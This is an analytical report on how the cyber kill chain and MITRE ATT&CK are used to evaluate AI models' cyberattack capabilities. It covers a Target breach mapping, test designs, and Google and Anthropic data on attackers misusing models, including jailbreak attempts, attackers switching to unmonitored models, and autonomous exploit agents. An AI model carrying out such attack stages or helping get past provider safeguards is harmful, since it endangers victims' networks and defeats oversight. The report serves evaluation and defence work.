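# The Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK in Evaluating the Cyber Capabilities of AI

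## How the kill chain and ATT&amp;CK divide a cyberattack

The cyber kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK are two schemes for breaking a cyberattack into parts. Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, published the kill chain in 2011. It splits an intrusion into seven stages in a fixed order, from studying the target to stealing data. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation working mainly for the US government, has kept since 2013. It sorts behaviour by the attacker's goal and then by the method of reaching it, and has no fixed order. Both began as tools for people defending corporate and government networks, who still use them to investigate break-ins, plan defences and compare security products.

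Since about 2024, the companies that build large AI models and the outside groups that test them have also used the two schemes to evaluate whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. That question is too large to test directly. An attack on a company may last months, requires many skills, and depends on how the victim has set up its network. A model that can't complete a whole attack may still be very good at a part that used to take a skilled person weeks, and one success against a practice network doesn't mean the model will succeed against the next. It would also be illegal to test the model on a real victim. So evaluators divide the attack into parts, test the model on those, and try to infer from the results whether it could carry out the whole. Their conclusions depend a good deal on where they divide the attack, and the kill chain and ATT&CK divide it in different places.

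### The seven stages of the kill chain

The kill chain comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion*. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, whose incident response team faced what the trade calls advanced persistent threats: well-funded groups that return year after year for the same military or commercial secrets. They borrowed the name from US military doctrine, which describes a strike as six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls them a chain because a failure at any one interrupts the whole. In a network intrusion it is the intruder who has to get through every step. These are the seven that they set out:

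1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses targets and reads up on them, for instance by combing conference websites and mailing lists for names, email addresses and details of the technology in use.
2. Weaponization: the attacker joins an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to a program for remote control, and packs both into something deliverable. A PDF or an Office document is typical.
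3. Delivery: the package travels to the victim. From 2004 to 2010 Lockheed Martin's team saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks most often.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run, usually through a flaw in an application or the operating system, sometimes because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the remote-control program settles on the machine, so that the attacker keeps access.
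6. Command and control: the compromised machine calls out to a server that the attacker runs. Through this channel a person can now work inside the network by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for. Most often this is exfiltration, taking data out of the victim's network. It can also be damage to data or systems, or lateral movement, going from the first compromised machine to others.

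The stages differ greatly in size. Weaponization is typically done by an automated tool, while the seventh stage covers nearly everything an intruder does after gaining a foothold, which in a large network can be most of the work. This difference hardly mattered for the kill chain's original purpose. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to shift defenders' attention to the early stages, because the usual practice at the time was to respond only after a compromise, by which point four stages had passed.

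The kill chain paper's central claim is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". The paper applies this idea in a grid with the seven stages as rows and six kinds of defensive action as columns: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. A defender fills the cells with the measures available. At delivery, an alert employee may detect a malicious email and a filter may deny it entry; at exploitation, a software patch removes the flaw; at command and control, a firewall rule cuts the channel. In the published example, the "destroy" column is empty. Empty cells help a defender decide where to spend money next.

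A case from March 2009 illustrates this reasoning. On 3 March the Lockheed Martin team caught an email, sent to five users, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A second email came the next day from the same sender, with a different subject but the same exploit. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to Microsoft and defenders. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May, so patching could not have helped. But the attackers had sent the third email through the same internet address as the second, and had kept the same method of packing the file, remote-control program and control server. The defenders were already watching for these traces and blocked the email on delivery. The attackers did not reach the seventh stage in any of the three attempts.

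A company chose this single case to illustrate its own method, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. The attackers failed because they reused parts of earlier intrusions, and the claim that breaking one link stops an attack depends on such reuse. Hutchins and colleagues say that reuse makes repeated intrusions easier to sustain, and that a defender who recognises the reused parts forces the attacker to replace them. They left modelling the costs and benefits of reuse to later research.

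### Tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures

ATT&CK describes attacks in more detail than high-level models such as the kill chain, and with more context than databases of software flaws. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) argue in *MITRE ATT&CK* that this finer scheme is needed because high-level models help people understand the general course of an attack but do not convey the individual actions, how they relate to one another, or which defences apply to each. A defender who knows only that an intruder has reached "actions on objectives", for example, still knows little about what to look for in the logs. Databases of software flaws are very specific but give almost no context about when an attacker would want to use a given flaw.

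ATT&CK grew out of a research programme that MITRE ran from 2010 on a live section of its own corporate network, in which one team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them. To plan the attacks and score the detection, the teams needed a common list of what attackers do. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013 and released it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, mostly for Windows networks. Later versions added macOS, Linux and cloud services, and MITRE built separate catalogues for mobile phones and industrial control systems. This report is concerned with Enterprise, the part for ordinary business networks.

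ATT&CK has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting passwords, which ATT&CK calls Credential Access. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as OS Credential Dumping, which means extracting passwords that the operating system has stored. Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques, in this case by where the system stores the passwords. Each technique has an ID made up of a T and four digits, and a sub-technique's ID adds a point and three more digits. Procedures are the most detailed level and describe the particular ways a named group has carried out a technique against real victims. One procedure can involve several techniques.

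A technique can serve more than one goal. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), the entry for technique T1078, covers attackers who log in with genuine credentials. One of its examples is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, in which the Sandworm group used valid accounts to gain higher privileges, move through the corporate network and maintain access to it. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags, so a technique can have more than one.

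A tag has no position in a sequence, and this is the main structural difference from the kill chain. In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* the organisation states that its tactics are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion, because an attacker's goals change as an operation goes on. It is easy to miss, since MITRE displays the catalogue as a matrix with the tactics as columns, and the columns read from left to right much like a chain. The current fifteen are:

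- Reconnaissance, and Resource Development (acquiring servers, accounts and tools)
- Initial Access, Execution (getting code to run) and Persistence (keeping access)
- Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment and Credential Access
- Discovery (learning what the network contains), Lateral Movement and Collection
- Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact (damaging, altering or locking up data and systems)

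ATT&CK can describe an attack correctly even if the intruder cycles through Discovery, Credential Access and Lateral Movement a dozen times or skips Persistence.

The other distinctive thing about ATT&CK is where its entries come from. MITRE's staff draw them largely from public reports of real incidents. They also admit some published work by red teams, testers who play the attacker with the owner's permission, because real attackers tend to pick such work up. A technique that is possible in theory but that nobody is likely to use stays out. The rule keeps the list honest, at a price. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never make the vast majority of discovered incidents public, and that reports on Linux and Mac systems are scarcer than reports on Windows. For an AI evaluator the consequence is that a test built from ATT&CK is a test of what human attackers have already done and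 somebody has written up. If a model found a new way in, there would be no ID number waiting for it. (MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems themselves.)

ATT&CK's entries also vary in breadth. By 2020 some techniques had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour, so MITRE introduced sub-techniques that year. Some unevenness remains, and part of it is deliberate. Process Injection, a way of hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry with several sub-techniques. SQL injection, one of the most common ways of attacking websites, has no entry of its own. Strom and colleagues treat it as a detail of Exploit Public-Facing Application, regardless of its difficulty for the attacker, because it is one way of exploiting a flaw in exposed software and defenders detect and prevent the different ways similarly.

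They also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Some techniques consist of ordinary commands that administrators run every day, so an alarm for each one would be useless, and most techniques allow more procedures than anyone can list in advance. They write that anyone who claims to cover a technique should be able to explain which procedures the claim includes. This advice was meant for defenders, but it also applies to evaluating AI models. A model that passes one exercise labelled "Lateral Movement" has shown that it can carry out one procedure, and passing exercises for 60 per cent of the techniques does not mean it has completed 60 per cent of an attack.

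### Size and versions

MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year. The current version, 20, was released on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). Version 19, released on 28 April, had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, so the growth is only a minor inconvenience for anyone keeping count.

The larger change came with version 19 itself. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how it split a long-standing tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth, which covers staying out of sight, and Defense Impairment, which covers weakening the victim's protections. There is a good case for the split, because these are quite different tasks for an attacker or a model. But a result published under "Defense Evasion" before April 2026 has no counterpart in the present matrix, and comparing it with newer results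 would require sorting the individual techniques again. If a developer reported success under ten of fourteen tactics in 2025 and ten of fifteen in late 2026, readers could not tell from those counts whether its model had improved, worsened or stayed the same.

MITRE has changed ATT&CK's tactics before. It separated Collection from Exfiltration after deciding that gathering data and removing it happen at different times and leave different traces. It added Impact in 2019 because ransomware and other destructive attacks had become too common to leave out of a scheme designed around information theft. Each change made the catalogue describe real attacks better but made older counts a little harder to use. Evaluators can deal with this by giving the version number and publishing results by technique as well as by tactic.

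### The Target breach in both models

The breach of the American retailer Target in late 2013 is a good case for comparing the two frameworks, because investigators and journalists covered it heavily and a US Senate committee analyzed it stage by stage using the kill chain. The attackers stole 40 million payment card numbers and 70 million records of customers' personal details. Target never confirmed how they got in. *Breaking the Target* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the events from several sources and follows the best-supported account.

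According to that account, the attackers began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had a login to Target's billing system. By September 2013 a phishing email had put password-stealing malware on Fazio's machines. In mid-November the attackers used Fazio's credentials to enter Target's network, moved from its business section to the section that ran the tills, and tested their malware on a few of them. By 30 November the malware was on most of Target's tills in the United States, reading card numbers from memory as customers paid. It sent the numbers to servers inside Target's network that the attackers had taken over, and on 2 December the attackers began moving the data to servers outside. Target's security software raised alarms on 30 November and 2 December, but nobody acted on them. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice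 on 12 December.

The middle column of the table below comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that relies on press coverage and expert analyses rather than on Target's own forensic work. The right-hand column applies the definitions in ATT&CK version 20 to the same events. MITRE has not published this labelling.

| What happened | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic and technique |
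|---|---|---|
| Possible web searches for Target's suppliers | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance (unconfirmed) |
| Infected email to Fazio | Weaponization, Delivery | Initial Access: Phishing |
| Entry to Target with Fazio's credentials | Delivery | Initial Access: Valid Accounts, Trusted Relationship |
| Movement from the billing system towards the tills | Installation | Discovery, Lateral Movement (techniques unknown) |
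| Malware placed on the tills, starting up with the system | Delivery, Installation | Persistence: Create or Modify System Process |
| Data-moving malware disguised as a legitimate product | None given | Stealth: Masquerading |
| Card numbers read from the tills' memory | Exploitation | Collection: Data from Local System |
| Card numbers gathered on internal servers | Exploitation | Collection: Data Staged |
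| Contact between Target's network and the outside | Command and control | Command and Control (technique unknown) |
| Data sent out in busy shopping hours | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration: Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, Scheduled Transfer |

The kill chain version is most useful for analysing the defence, because at every stage the committee's staff could name something that might have stopped the theft. Target could have put less information for its suppliers on the open web. Fazio could have used anti-malware software that scanned in real time, instead of a free program that did not. A second login factor for contractors might have made the stolen password useless, and a list of approved destinations might have stopped an upload to Russia. Above all, Target's staff could have answered the alarms. A list of ATT&CK techniques for the same breach would leave out the unanswered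 alarms, because it describes only what the attackers did.

The seven stages describe the attack less well. The committee applied a single chain to two break-ins, one at Fazio and one at Target. The attackers needed only a password to enter Target, not an exploit, so the staff used "Exploitation" for the moment when the malware started copying card data. Hutchins and colleagues would have called that an action on objectives. The staff also put movement through the network under "Installation", although the 2011 definitions mention it under the seventh stage. These choices were reasonable, given that the model was designed around malicious attachments, but they show that two careful analysts can put the same behaviour in different stages. Pooling results from several evaluations by stage name is likely to run into the same problem.

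ATT&CK avoids most of this because it has separate tactics for moving between machines and for gathering data before removing it. It labels the abuse of a contractor's access Trusted Relationship, where the kill chain has only "Delivery". The evidence for a label can also be quite precise. Dell SecureWorks' *Inside a Targeted Point-of-Sale Data Breach* (2014) describes the till malware registering itself as a system service that Windows starts at every boot, which is enough to support the Persistence entry in the table.

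When such evidence is missing, analysts handle the gap differently under the two models. Under the kill chain, an analyst who has proof of a late stage can assume that the earlier ones succeeded. The Senate staff reasoned this way about command and control. They did not know the method, but the attackers had clearly kept a line of communication open for weeks. Strom and colleagues tell analysts to record a technique only if a source reports it or nothing else could explain the events. By that standard, an analyst can assign two tactics but no technique to the most important step in the Target breach, the move from a billing system to the tills. Investigators suspected that the attackers had misused a default account in management software, but nobody has publicly confirmed this or ruled it out.

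A list of techniques also loses the order of events. Without dates, the right-hand column could describe a theft that took an afternoon. *Attack Flow v3* (2022), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, is meant to address this. It notes that defenders usually track behaviours one at a time while attackers use them in sequence, and it offers a format for recording the links between them. The Center's *Example Flows* includes the Target breach.

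Neither framework records effort, which is the most serious omission for judging AI. Nothing in the table shows which steps were hard, how long each took or what it cost, and experts disagreed even about how sophisticated the malware was. The Senate Commerce Committee quotes a McAfee director who called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting" and a Homeland Security official who called it "incredibly sophisticated". The basic version sold on criminal forums for about $2,000. If the malware was cheap and the route to the tills took weeks of skilled work, an AI model that writes such malware would have saved these attackers little, while one that finds such routes would have saved them a great deal. The stage and technique names are the same whichever step was hard, so an evaluator needs another source for the difficulty, time and cost of each step.

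### Four kinds of test

After dividing an attack into stages or tactics, evaluators commonly use four kinds of test to measure a model's performance on the parts. What a result for a stage or tactic means depends on the kind of test.

The simplest tests use knowledge questions. The model answers multiple-choice or short written questions about attacks and defences, such as which ATT&CK technique a paragraph from an incident report describes. Evaluators can write thousands of these questions, spread them evenly over the ATT&CK matrix and mark them automatically. The results show only whether the model knows about topics such as lateral movement, and a good textbook contains the same information.

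A capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained hacking exercise, long popular in student competitions, in which the player passes by finding a hidden string of text called the flag. A language model by itself only produces text, so to let it act, testers run it inside an agent scaffold, software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, see the result and try again. The flag makes success unambiguous. But most challenges focus on one or two skills, often close to the kill chain's exploitation stage, and the designer has already done much of the tedious work a real attacker would face. The player is given the target, a solution certainly exists, and usually nobody is watching for intruders.

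A cyber range is a simulated network with several machines, user accounts and sometimes working defences, in which an attack can run over many steps. For example, a password found on one machine may give access to the next. Evaluators can see how far a model gets and where it stops, which they can't learn from separate exercises. Ranges are expensive to build, and each one represents only the network its designers had in mind.

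Uplift studies test people rather than models, measuring how much AI improves what an attacker can do, or how fast and cheaply they can do it. Researchers usually give the same task to two groups, one with the AI system and one with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how many people succeed and how long they take. This comes closer than the other three to measuring what worries governments and developers, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. These studies are also slow and expensive. Participants vary widely in skill, so small groups produce imprecise results, and the results apply only to people like those who took part. A tool that makes a beginner a passable intruder may not help an expert, or the reverse.

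## Sorting observed AI misuse by attack stage

In addition to test results, AI companies have some evidence of what attackers ask models to do, because the models run on company servers and staff can examine the conversations of users they suspect. Google has sorted this evidence by kill chain stage, and Anthropic has sorted it by ATT&CK tactic and technique. The results help evaluators decide what to test. People also cite them to show which parts of an attack AI is making more dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence for that.

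### From a conversation to a label

A provider has up to three kinds of record. Account data show when and from where someone used the model. Conversations show what the user asked for and what the model gave back. A provider that investigates break-ins for clients, as Google does through its Mandiant unit, also has evidence from victims' networks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) starts from government-backed hacking groups that its analysts were already tracking. The analysts matched technical traces of those groups to activity on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and then reviewed the prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. This method picks up requests that look harmless on their own. For example, one group asked about character encoding in a file-sharing program, which counted as misuse only because of who was asking. The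 method misses attackers whom nobody has identified yet.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines accounts that Anthropic banned after automated safeguards or its own investigators found malicious cyber activity. Because this approach starts from behaviour, it can catch attackers who were not previously known, though an attacker who keeps each request innocuous has a better chance of avoiding detection. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. They do not report how often two people labelling the same account would have agreed.

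Agreement between analysts matters because the same activity can be labelled in different ways. Suppose a user asks for a program that copies documents from infected computers, and then for changes that make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. Under the kill chain, this is only weaponization. Under ATT&CK, an analyst could record Malware (developing it), Obfuscated Files or Information, and Data from Local System. The last label belongs to Collection, which attackers do after breaking in, but this user may not have broken into anything. The analyst has to decide whether a label describes what the user was doing at the time or what the program is meant to do later, and a table of results won't show which they chose.

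### Google's examples for each stage

The January 2025 report covers Google's research from 2024, a spokesperson told TechTarget. Google's analysts found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Iranian and Chinese groups used it most. More than ten Iranian groups used it, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 per cent of Iranian use, much of it related to phishing. Russian groups made little use of Gemini, mainly for coding.

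A few months later, the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same team's records and reported that they covered over 12,000 instances. Both publications include a table of examples by stage, condensed here.

| Stage | January 2025 report | DeepMind paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Research on military bodies, defence experts and IT companies | Research on target organisations and their staff, and on publicly known software flaws |
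| Weaponization | Rewriting public malware in another programming language | Malicious scripts, fake company profiles |
| Delivery | Phishing techniques, text aimed at a US defence organisation | Together with exploitation: more persuasive fraud emails, phishing, attacks on routers |
| Exploitation | Research on publicly known software flaws | Listed with delivery |
| Installation | Putting an Outlook add-in on computers unnoticed | The same |
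| Command and control | Commands for administering a Windows network | The same |
| Actions on objectives | Extracting email from Gmail, uploading large files | Finding sensitive documents in large data stores, automated theft from Gmail accounts |

The two tables come from the same company and overlap heavily, but they classify some activities differently. One lists research on publicly known flaws under exploitation, and the other lists it under reconnaissance. The DeepMind table also lists reverse engineering of security software twice, once under reconnaissance and once under delivery and exploitation. Both tables put Windows administration commands under command and control, which Hutchins and colleagues used to mean the channel to the attacker's server. The kill chain has no stage that naturally fits some of the misuse, such as North Korean groups using Gemini to draft cover letters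 and research jobs, probably to get IT workers hired covertly by Western companies.

Neither table gives a count for any stage. Rodriguez and colleagues chart how common various techniques were within reconnaissance, but their table doesn't show whether reconnaissance made up 20 or 80 per cent of the 12,000 instances. A single example is enough to fill a row, which may explain why the January report refers to "several phases" of the attack in its main text and "all phases" in a highlighted quotation. Both descriptions can be true, although "all phases" sounds much worse.

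It is also unclear what the 12,000 figure counts. One version of the DeepMind abstract refers to "attempts to use AI in cyberattacks", while another refers to "AI involvement in cyber incidents". The word "incident" suggests that something happened to a victim, but an attempt may be one question typed into a chatbot. When describing the data, Rodriguez and colleagues do not say whether they counted prompts, conversations, accounts or campaigns, and the threat group's summary of its findings gives no total to compare. If they counted prompts, a single hacker could account for hundreds.

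The entries in these tables are better described as attempts, because the tables record what attackers wanted and at least one entry is a request that failed. The DeepMind table includes research into advanced phishing of Gmail users, but according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the people who asked Gemini for help with this did not get it. Gemini also refused requests that followed publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training.

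In early 2025, the group found that attackers were using AI to troubleshoot code, do research and write or translate text. Overall, AI helped them work faster and at higher volume, but the group saw no sign that it gave them new capabilities. It compared the benefit for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two established toolkits that both professional testers and criminals use.

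### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues published a larger and more precise study in June 2026, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only banned accounts that left enough detail to label. This produced 13,873 observations, which cover 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics of ATT&CK version 18. About 99 per cent of the observations fall under ATT&CK's Enterprise catalogue and the rest under its catalogue for mobile phones.

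| What accounts used the model for | Tactic in version 18 | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malware development | Resource Development | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Defense Evasion | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | Collection | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Defense Evasion | 54.9% |
| Any lateral movement | Lateral Movement | 6.5% |

Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, present in 84.4 per cent of accounts. MITRE had already split it into two tactics by the time the study came out. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, which made up 0.7 per cent of observations. Lateral movement, impact, exfiltration and privilege escalation together made up 8.7 per cent. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly to prepare and much less to make decisions inside a live network.

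The two percentages for lateral movement differ so much because one is a share of observations and the other is a share of accounts. Accounts average 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, which suggests that an observation is one technique recorded once per account, however often the user came back to it. If so, someone who asked about phishing one afternoon adds as much to the total as someone who ran phishing campaigns for six months. A tactic's share of observations also depends on how many entries MITRE has made for it. Defense Evasion had 64 across the Enterprise and mobile catalogues. Lateral Movement has far fewer, so its share would be smaller even if every account used it. The share of accounts is the better guide, and at 6.5 per cent it is still low.

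The division into early and late use is less reliable than it looks. More than half of the accounts are labeled Data from Local System, which means taking files from a compromised computer, a late step in any attack. Either most of these users were already inside somebody's network, which would be hard to reconcile with the rarity of lateral movement, or, as seems more likely, many of them were writing malware designed to take files once someone deployed it. In that case, the label describes the malware's purpose, and the same could be true of other techniques that the study treats as signs of a live intrusion.

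### The ARiES risk score

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), because the number of techniques used doesn't show which accounts deserve most attention. The score has three components: the threat profile of the person or group, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

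The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one of them fails. ARiES adds its components instead, because Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would still be meaningful when one component was absent or unknown. They give two examples. In the first, a beginner with no harmful intent experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a working, self-spreading exploit. In the second, someone with clear criminal intent builds working malware, but investigators know of no victim.

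With invented marks out of ten, the beginner might get 0 for threat profile, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for potential impact. Multiplying these gives 0, which would hide the case, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. The sum is more useful to a company deciding which conversations to look at, but very different cases can have the same total. A notorious state group that got trivial help with a serious target could also score 17, with marks of 10, 1 and 6. Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict success. A high score isn't evidence of large uplift either, because uplift corresponds most closely to only one of the three components.

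The average score was 46.8, and the 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk account. Two more traditional signs were only weakly correlated with the score, at 0.27 for the number of techniques an account used and 0.28 for technical skill, with skill itself excluded from the score. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation between accounts. The group known as GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign largely through an AI agent in 2025, scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts used.

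They took skill out of the total because a score that includes skill will correlate with it. The result for lateral movement may need the same correction. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells (scripts that give an attacker remote control of a web server) carry the highest risk weight per actor in their scoring. If the scoring already treats these techniques as more dangerous, accounts that use them will score higher almost by definition.

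### Is misuse moving to later stages?

Anthropic published a shorter account of the study on the same day, and its first conclusion is that attackers "are using AI in the later, more complex stages" of their operations. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a shift over the year from gaining access to working inside a network. It cites an 8.9 per cent rise in Account Discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) and an 8.6 per cent fall in phishing.

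Guru and colleagues are more cautious in the longer study. They write that the top techniques and their frequency "didn't change much", and call the movement a "subtle directional shift". The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the concentration of AI use in the early part of an attack "remained stable". Besides the two changes in the shorter version, they report a 6.2 per cent rise in Automated Exfiltration and a 12 per cent fall in Develop Capabilities, which includes writing malware. All four changes point the same way, but they are four out of 482 techniques, and the study gives no full table of changes.

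The "8.9 per cent" increase could be relative or in percentage points. Guru and colleagues describe an increase in "occurrences" of the technique, which suggests a relative change, and they write "percentage points" elsewhere when they mean points. But they give no starting figure, so a reader can't check. Suppose each period contains 416 of the 832 accounts, and 30 per cent of those in the first period used Account Discovery. A relative rise of 8.9 per cent would bring the share to 32.7 per cent, whereas a rise of 8.9 points would bring it to 38.9 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about three points, so a 2.7-point rise could easily be chance, while an 8.9-point rise probably isn't. If the figure compares raw counts, it also depends on the number of accounts in each period, which they don't give.

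The change in risk scores is much larger. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose by 22.6 percentage points, from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to low- and mid-skilled users starting to ask for help with live operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. Using a cut-off can also exaggerate a change. If many accounts score just below medium risk, a small rise in everyone's score moves many of them into that category.

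On this evidence, attackers probably began using Claude slightly more for work inside networks, though most still used it to build tools. Anthropic's summary is right about the direction of the shift but overstates its size. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, a trade press article about the study, reports the shift and the 8.9 per cent figure but omits the finding that the overall pattern was stable.

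### Google's November 2026 report

The AI misuse Google reports has changed far more since early 2025 than these half-year figures suggest. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity gains and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. By September 2026, the group had seen a criminal use several AI agents together to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours, according to CyberInsider.

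The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold," treats an operation by Russian-speaking hackers as that threshold. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent. Its AI agents watch for security patches to widely used software, infer the flaw each patch fixes, write an exploit and launch it. Victims' data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Investigators also found scripts for internal reconnaissance, password guessing and installing web shells.

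In kill chain terms, writing the exploit is weaponization, launching it covers delivery and exploitation, and the web shells are installation. Otto reports that no human took part at any stage, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The scripts show that the hackers had automated tools for later steps, but not whether an agent or a person decided to run them. Even Google's narrower claim describes a large change from the rewritten malware and translated emails of 2024, because AI has taken over consecutive stages that people used to direct one by one.

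Other attackers are following. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state groups and criminals increasingly use multi-agent frameworks for multi-stage intrusions. Google saw two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Attackers' speed has changed more than their methods of entry. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) points out that exposed passwords and unpatched flaws remain the best route into a company, and that agents mainly take over the slow work of looking for them. According to Otto, the tools also leave noisy traces, so a watchful defender has a fair chance of noticing them.

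Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count includes every exploited zero-day known to Google, whether or not AI was involved. Exploit_agent can't explain the rise, since it works from flaws that vendors have already patched. AI may well have helped other attackers find new flaws, but the count alone can't show that.

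### Biases in misuse data

Google's reports describe AI giving attackers modest help in 2024 and automating attacks in late 2026. Real attacks have certainly changed, but part of the contrast arises because the later reports draw on more sources. The January 2025 findings on state groups came from prompts to Gemini. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was combining Gemini data with Mandiant's investigations and its own research. The evidence on exploit_agent includes the hackers' code and server, and some of the system's language models ran on the hackers' own hardware, where no provider could have seen the conversations.

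Every provider sees only its own users. An attacker can plan with one company's model, write code with another's and run a downloaded model inside the victim's network, and each company will see a fragment that looks like one stage. The figure for lateral movement in Anthropic's data may be low because attackers do that work by hand, prefer a model that nobody monitors for it, or tried Claude and went elsewhere after it refused. A safeguard that works well at one stage can therefore make attackers look uninterested in that stage.

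Changes in detection can also raise the share of high-risk attackers among banned accounts, even when the attackers themselves have not changed. Suppose that 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk attackers use a model in each half of a year, and that the provider always catches 10 per cent of the low-risk ones. If it catches 20 per cent of the high-risk ones in the first half and 40 per cent in the second, their share of banned accounts rises from 18 to 31 per cent. This is a practical concern for the next study of this kind, because Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has used their results to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users. Other things being equal, next year's data will contain more of those users.

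Selecting accounts for their detail has a similar effect. An account with one malicious question gives an analyst little to label, while a long session with a coding agent records many steps. Four-fifths of the accounts in the study involved misuse of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This may be because attackers prefer it, or because those accounts had enough detail to be included.

The most common mistake is to assume that frequent use means large uplift. Malware development ranks first in Anthropic's table, but when malware is cheap to buy, as it was in the Target breach, a model that writes it saves an attacker little. Some of the 54 accounts with lateral movement may belong to people who could not have got that far alone, and others to experts who had forgotten a command. High volume can also reflect failed attempts. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many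 websites, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Google found that most were probably AI-generated and did not work. A count of AI use by stage would record all of them under weaponization. To measure uplift, an analyst would need to know what the same people could have done without the model and how long it would have taken them, which a provider's logs don't show.

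## Estimating what each stage costs the attacker

In the DeepMind study that drew on Google's 12,000 misuse records, Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to supply the baseline those records lack. They asked security experts how much each stage of a real attack would cost a person working without AI, and the answers give each stage's share of the total cost.

### The cost-collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it sharply reduces the time, money or rare skill that some attack stages have required. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months. These requirements have limited such attacks to groups with money and experienced staff. If a model does most of the work, more people can attempt the attack, and those already capable of it can attack more often. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) emphasize the second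 effect in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, DeepMind's short summary of the study, where they say that reducing these requirements raises the risk of attacks at greater scale.

A model that could only do what experts already do would still be dangerous if it did the work for a hundredth of the price. A high test score isn't alarming by itself, because the step it measures may already have been cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues complain that evaluators had been reporting scores without connecting them to attackers' costs, which left defenders unsure how to respond to a model that was good at, say, reverse engineering.

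"Cost" here includes the time a stage takes, the labour, the specialised knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the stage against many targets. Time and labour convert easily into money, but specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repetition are much harder to price, which causes problems later in the analysis.

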